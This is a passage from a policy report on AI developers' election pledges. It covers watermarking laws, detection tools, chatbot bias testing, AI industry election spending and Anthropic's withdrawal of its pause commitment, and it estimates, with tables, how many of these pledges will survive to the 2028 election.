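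China has required both visible labels and hidden metadata since September 2025, according to Starling Lab's *Data Integrity in the AI Era* (2026), and Utah and Washington have passed laws similar to California's.

### What the laws have changed so far

The clearest effect is on text. On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced text watermarks in the EU to comply with the AI Act. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes the technology as early and significantly limited. OpenAI had marked images voluntarily since 2024, but it has so far announced text watermarks only in the EU, where the law requires them. Katz had expected companies to apply the stricter rules everywhere, because running separate versions is inconvenient and expensive.

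The evidence on images and audio is weaker. OpenAI added SynthID to audio two days before the laws took effect and had added it to images ten weeks earlier. The company may have been preparing for the laws, but it had also been expanding its marks for two years without being legally required to. Some other companies publicly committed to watermarking only after the laws took effect, which is better evidence that legal pressure worked.

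Indicator and Witness, a human rights organisation, then looked for the checkers that the laws require. They examined 13 companies whose products exceeded California's threshold by outside traffic estimates, among them Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney, ElevenLabs and TikTok. Seven did not appear to have a public checker. Only one of the other six companies' checkers identified every image made by that company's own tool, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Indicator wrote that the seven seemed to be breaking the law, though only a regulator or a court can decide that. Some companies may have added or improved checkers since the test in August.

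The Brennan Center's results are not evidence of a breach, because California requires developers to offer a checker but not to build it into their chatbots. A company could comply with the law even if its chatbot misidentified an AI-generated picture as a real photograph when a voter asked.

The companies have reacted differently to these laws than they did when the EU gave legal weight to its disinformation code. They dropped 31% of their measures under that code before the audits began, but 82 companies and organisations signed the part of the EU's voluntary code on AI content that commits them to building a detector. Refusing to sign would gain a company little, because the legal duty to mark AI content applies either way. Marking a file also doesn't require anyone to judge whether a political claim is true, which is the kind of judgment platforms gave up most often.

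Voters gained little from the laws before the midterms, because California's rules for platforms had not yet taken effect. From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for marks that follow widely adopted standards and let users inspect them, much as Warner asked platforms to do in March. C2PA metadata probably qualifies, since an industry coalition maintains it as an open standard, but it is less clear that Google's SynthID does. If it doesn't, a platform could comply without looking for SynthID, the mark most likely to survive a screenshot.

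## How far the platform record applies to AI developers

California and the EU now require AI developers to mark the images their tools make, but most of the developers' other election promises are still voluntary. Social media platforms have the longest record of keeping or dropping such promises, and by January 2025 they had dropped six of fourteen election rules. Their record is a good guide to what AI developers will do only if developers face similar pressures and temptations.

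### What the two industries share

Some AI developers also run social media platforms. Google runs YouTube and makes Gemini, Meta runs Facebook and makes Meta AI, and X belongs to the company behind Grok. Mark Zuckerberg, who ended fact-checking in the US, will also decide what images Meta AI may generate before the 2028 election. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which published the most detailed plans for 2026, have no such history.

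In the US, neither social media platforms nor AI developers face a set penalty for breaking their election promises. An AI developer could delete its election policy at any time, as YouTube deleted its rule on election fraud claims.

Conservative politicians who accused platforms of censorship now also accuse chatbots of bias. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, whose committee had investigated the platforms, subpoenaed 16 technology companies to learn whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in their AI products, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. That summer Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, alleging that their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last of five presidents on antisemitism. He called this a "new wave of censorship targeted at our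 President" in his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*.

Two law professors told Platformer that the companies would have a strong legal case if they resisted. One of them, Evelyn Douek of Stanford, added that "the formal rule doesn't matter" if companies would rather appease politicians than fight them.

The complaint is about what chatbots say about politicians, so it gives a company no reason to let people make up polling dates. But it does affect the election plans. Anthropic opened its 2026 plan with the political evenhandedness of its models, and OpenAI closed its own with the same subject, as Bernard noticed. In *Joint Letter to AI Companies on Election* (May 2026), Representatives Michael Lawler and Josh Gottheimer asked seven companies to promise in writing not to down-rank official campaign websites in political answers, which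 would let candidates supply more of the content of those answers.

Developers also work hardest just before a vote, as platforms did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published plans in the seven months before the midterms, and Axios noted that OpenAI had made similar efforts before the 2024 election. Silva and Schwanke, who built the platform timeline, describe platforms as moving from a reactive approach to a proactive one, then back to a less active one. AI developers have not yet gone a full year after an election with this many election measures they could withdraw.

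### What is different about AI developers

A platform has to find a false post among everything its users publish, often after many people have seen it. A developer's model handles every request and can refuse before the fake exists. Refusing costs no more than answering, whereas Meta had to pay fact-checkers. Cost cutting probably made it easier for platforms to drop rules that needed people to judge contested claims, but it gives developers less reason to drop a rule that a model applies.

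A developer also can't leave a political dispute as easily as a platform can. YouTube stopped judging claims about the 2020 election simply by leaving the videos up. But a chatbot has to write something when a user asks who won, and the developers' own measures of bias now count even a refusal against it.

Developers would lose little money by turning away deceptive campaigns. Anthropic's October estimate of misuse came to about five conversations in 250,000. Honest campaigns are a bigger market, and developers are moving towards it. Anthropic has allowed ordinary campaign content since 2025, and OpenAI began selling advertising in 2026. Promises to stay out of this market cost developers the most, and Twitter dropped its ban on political ads when it needed revenue.

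Investigators can sometimes trace a fake to the tool that made it, and then the company behind the tool is blamed by name. This happened to ElevenLabs after the imitation of President Biden's voice in New Hampshire, and the company still had election rules more than two years later. OpenAI's public checker makes such tracing easier, as long as the marks it looks for survive.

Outsiders can also test a chatbot with a short, small study. The audit of Facebook's political ads needed seven months and 33.8 million ads. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton, took four days and 160 volunteers in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension asked ChatGPT election questions through each volunteer's own account, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated the political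 slant of each answer without knowing which setting had produced it.

ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Answers given with memory on also leaned slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers call these results preliminary.

Such tests would reveal a lapse like Twitter's in 2021 within weeks if somebody ran them between elections. Most testers use the developer interface instead of real accounts. The Princeton team designed its study to avoid this weakness. A tester with a new account might find that a safeguard still works in 2027 even if it fails for people who have used the product for years.

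Testing has also spread to other countries. Before Brazil's 2026 elections, the campaign group Ekō found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI gave users false or misleading information and recommended candidates, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026).

### Open models and election spending

These differences suggest that AI pledges should last longer than platform rules. Two others point the opposite way.

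Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the developer can't enforce its rules. These models also weaken the case for rules at other companies, which can argue that if a campaign can get its fake from a free model, refusing to make it only loses customers. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* warned in February 2025 that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of such models, was giving more people who want to manipulate public debate access to AI tools, and treated this as a reason for companies to do more.

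AI companies and their backers have also begun to spend money on elections. Super PACs, which may spend without limit but may not coordinate with candidates, put $79 million of AI money into races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) takes that total from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The money came from two networks with opposite aims.

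| Network | Aim | Largest known donors | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light rules, set nationally and overriding state laws | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | $37.6 million |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic, $20 million to an affiliated nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million | About $41 million |

The first network's spending comes from the same tracker, in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The second network's is approximate because it is the remainder of the $79 million. Andreessen and Horowitz are venture capitalists, and Brockman is OpenAI's president. WYSU (2026) reported Anthropic's $20 million gift, which the company announced in February. Meta had another $65 million in two committees that were still dormant in June, according to an independent tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026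 Elections*.

According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic stipulated that nobody could use its gift on elections. This condition is weaker than it seems, because a group that receives $20 million for other work can spend more of its remaining money on candidates.

The networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in one primary in the state. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest general election races also lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

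Even so, the spending could affect pledges in two ways. Leading the Future wants a federal law that would override state AI rules. If broad enough, it could remove California's requirement that developers mark AI media, leaving only their voluntary promise to do so in the US. The spending also creates a conflict of interest, since ChatGPT answers voters' questions about candidates whom OpenAI's president has helped to fund. None of the chatbot tests described earlier checked whether answers favoured those candidates, though this would be cheap to test.

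AI industry spending doesn't always keep the politicians it supports from criticizing technology companies. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $985,500 supporting Representative Joe Morelle, who in October helped lead the letter accusing technology companies of "backsliding" on election security. Other money is harder to trace. The network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis.

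### Anthropic's pledge to pause

At least one AI developer has also withdrawn a voluntary commitment, though not one about elections. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing more dangerous models and committed it to pausing if it reached a danger threshold without them. On 24 February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause, which had lasted 29 months. The six platform rules that ended had a median lifetime of 28 months.

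Anthropic had already weakened the pledge once. The first version let the company loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund traced these changes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI policy research group.

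Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. The think tank RAND considered the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible".

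Competition drove much of this. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would set the pace.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, which outside experts would review in certain circumstances. It kept the safeguards it already had.

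The sharpest criticism was about trust. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the pledge, and that Anthropic now offered "no commitments, only statements of intent". He quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for breaking its word.

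Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it needed to use it. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, also thought it better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow. But they remained worried that other developers, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, would weaken those policies too, and that Anthropic would still be judging its own progress.

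Nine months later Anthropic did something close to what it had stopped promising. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but wrote of building AI safely that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

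A company can stop enforcing a rule that it leaves in writing, as Twitter did, or do something it no longer promises to do, as Anthropic did when it held back a model for six weeks after withdrawing its pledge. That delay was short, and Anthropic chose its timing and length, so it does not show that the company would have kept the old pledge.

Competition could end some election pledges, though it was not among the five explanations for the platforms' withdrawals. A developer that turns away political advertising or bulk campaign messages gives up business that others will take, and Anthropic now accepts campaign work that OpenAI refuses. Refusing to fake a picture of ballot stuffing, by contrast, loses a developer few customers. OpenAI's ban on "scaled" campaign messaging may also run into trouble similar to Anthropic's with its thresholds, since OpenAI has never said how many messages count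 as scaled.

### The odds for November 2028

The simplest estimate assumes that companies withdraw pledges at a constant rate, so that an old pledge is as likely to end next month as a new one. If half of all pledges end within m months, the share surviving t more months is

S(t) = 2^(−t/m)

The presidential election of November 2028 is 23 months away, rounded here to two years. With a median lifetime of 2.5 years (30 months), 57% of pledges would survive until then. With the platform rules' estimated median of 97 months, 84% would.

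That median depends on one programme, Meta's fact-checking, but a second method gives almost the same result. The fourteen rules were in force for a combined 780 months, and six of them ended in that time, or one for every 130 months. If rules end at a constant rate, the median is 130 × ln 2, or about 90 months.

| Source of m | m, in months | Survive 24 more months |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the six rules that ended | 28 | 55% |
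| Illustration of 2.5 years | 30 | 57% |
| One ending per 130 months in force | 90 | 83% |
| Median of all fourteen rules | 97 | 84% |

The figure in the first row is too low because it leaves out the eight rules that were still in force. The 95% interval around the 83% is wide, from 67% to 93%, because only six rules had ended. It may still be too narrow, because it treats the companies as independent.

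Rules on different subjects lasted for very different lengths of time, so a single figure for all pledges would be misleading. Below, the same method is applied to each subject separately.

| Subject of platform rule | Combined months in force | Endings | Survive 24 more months |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to vote | 306 | 0 | At least 79% |
| Advertising | 216 | 1 | 89% |
| Help for users | 186 | 2 | 77% |
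| Who won | 72 | 3 | 37% |

The figure for voting rules is the lowest share compatible with no endings at the 95% level.

AI developers' record since 2024 is worse than these averages. Of the eleven election rules and services in the earlier comparison that existed in 2024, the companies dropped five, narrowed two and kept two, and the fate of the other two is unclear. The list exaggerates the losses, because it includes three changes to a single Anthropic policy and leaves out bans that never changed, such as those on deceiving voters. Still, it is a reason to expect less of promises that lose a developer customers.

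The next table gives the chance that each kind of pledge will be both in force and acted on at the November 2028 election. The ranges are this report's own estimates, based on the platform record and adjusted by judgment. The last column uses the five levels of verifiability set out at the start: public statement, self-report, test by outsiders, access to data, and audit or legal penalty.

| Pledge | Chance | Verifiability |
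|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks on AI images and audio (OpenAI, Google) | 90–97% | Level 5 |
| Ban on misleading people about how to vote (OpenAI, Anthropic) | 80–90% | Level 3 for refusals, 2 for action against customers |
| Official voting information in chatbots (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google) | 80–90% | Level 3 |
| No realistic pictures of election interference (OpenAI) | 55–75% | Level 3 |
| Ban on mass campaign messages (OpenAI) | 40–60% | Level 3 for refusals, 2 for action against customers |
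| Refusal of political ads (OpenAI) | 35–55% | Level 3 |
| A successor to the Munich accord | 25–45% | Level 2, unless it includes an audit |

Marks come first because the law now requires them. Congress could override California's act, but the EU's rules would remain.

The estimate for the ban on misleading voters is 86%, the product of two judgments. The written rule has about a 95% chance of surviving, since every platform kept its equivalent and the rule places almost no burden on a developer. If it survives, there is about a 90% chance that the company still enforces it. Enforcement is harder to check than the written rule, because outsiders can see a model refuse a request but can't see that a company failed to close an account.

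Companies offer voting information around elections, so each will have to decide again in 2028 whether to provide it. Renewal is more likely because a presidential election draws more attention than the midterms did, and because Google has worked with Democracy Works since 2018. The odds would be higher if Perplexity's hub were still active. They cover only whether the service will be offered, not whether the chatbot's answers will be right.

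OpenAI's rule on pictures of election interference passed an outside test in October 2026, but its older promise to decline pictures of real candidates seems to have lapsed within 33 months. The newer rule could also lapse when OpenAI next replaces its image generator.

Two AI developers' bans on campaign messages provide direct evidence. Anthropic's 2024 ban lasted 15 months before the company narrowed it, and OpenAI's was still in place after 34 months, in November 2026. One ending in a combined 49 months implies that 61% of such bans would last another two years. The table gives a lower estimate because OpenAI calls its limits provisional and competes with a company that has none.

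Judging by the platform record for advertising rules, OpenAI's refusal of political ads would have an 89% chance of lasting. That is much too high, because OpenAI made the promise for a single election cycle that is now over. Anyone who uses ChatGPT could notice if the refusal ended, and researchers could submit test ads as they did to TikTok.

Nobody renewed the Munich accord for the midterms. A new accord is still possible because Democrats in Congress will have subpoena power from January 2027, and because companies signed the Munich accord at the start of a presidential election year.

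The assumption of a constant withdrawal rate matters most, because five of the six withdrawals came in the 20 months from January 2022 to September 2023. At the rate in those months, about 61% of rules would survive two years, compared with about 96% at the rate in all the other months.

The odds therefore depend on whether 2027 and 2028 turn out like 2022 and 2023, when a party hostile to the rules gained power, companies cut staff and one rival showed that a company could back away from its rules and survive. All four platform rules on how to vote lasted through that period, so the ban on misleading voters should hold either way. OpenAI's promises on advertising, campaign messages and pictures are much more vulnerable, and another such period could end all three at once.

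The range will narrow in the year after the November 2026 midterms, because platforms made four of their six withdrawals within ten months after a federal election. A pledge that a developer still enforces in October 2027 will therefore be more likely to last than the table indicates.
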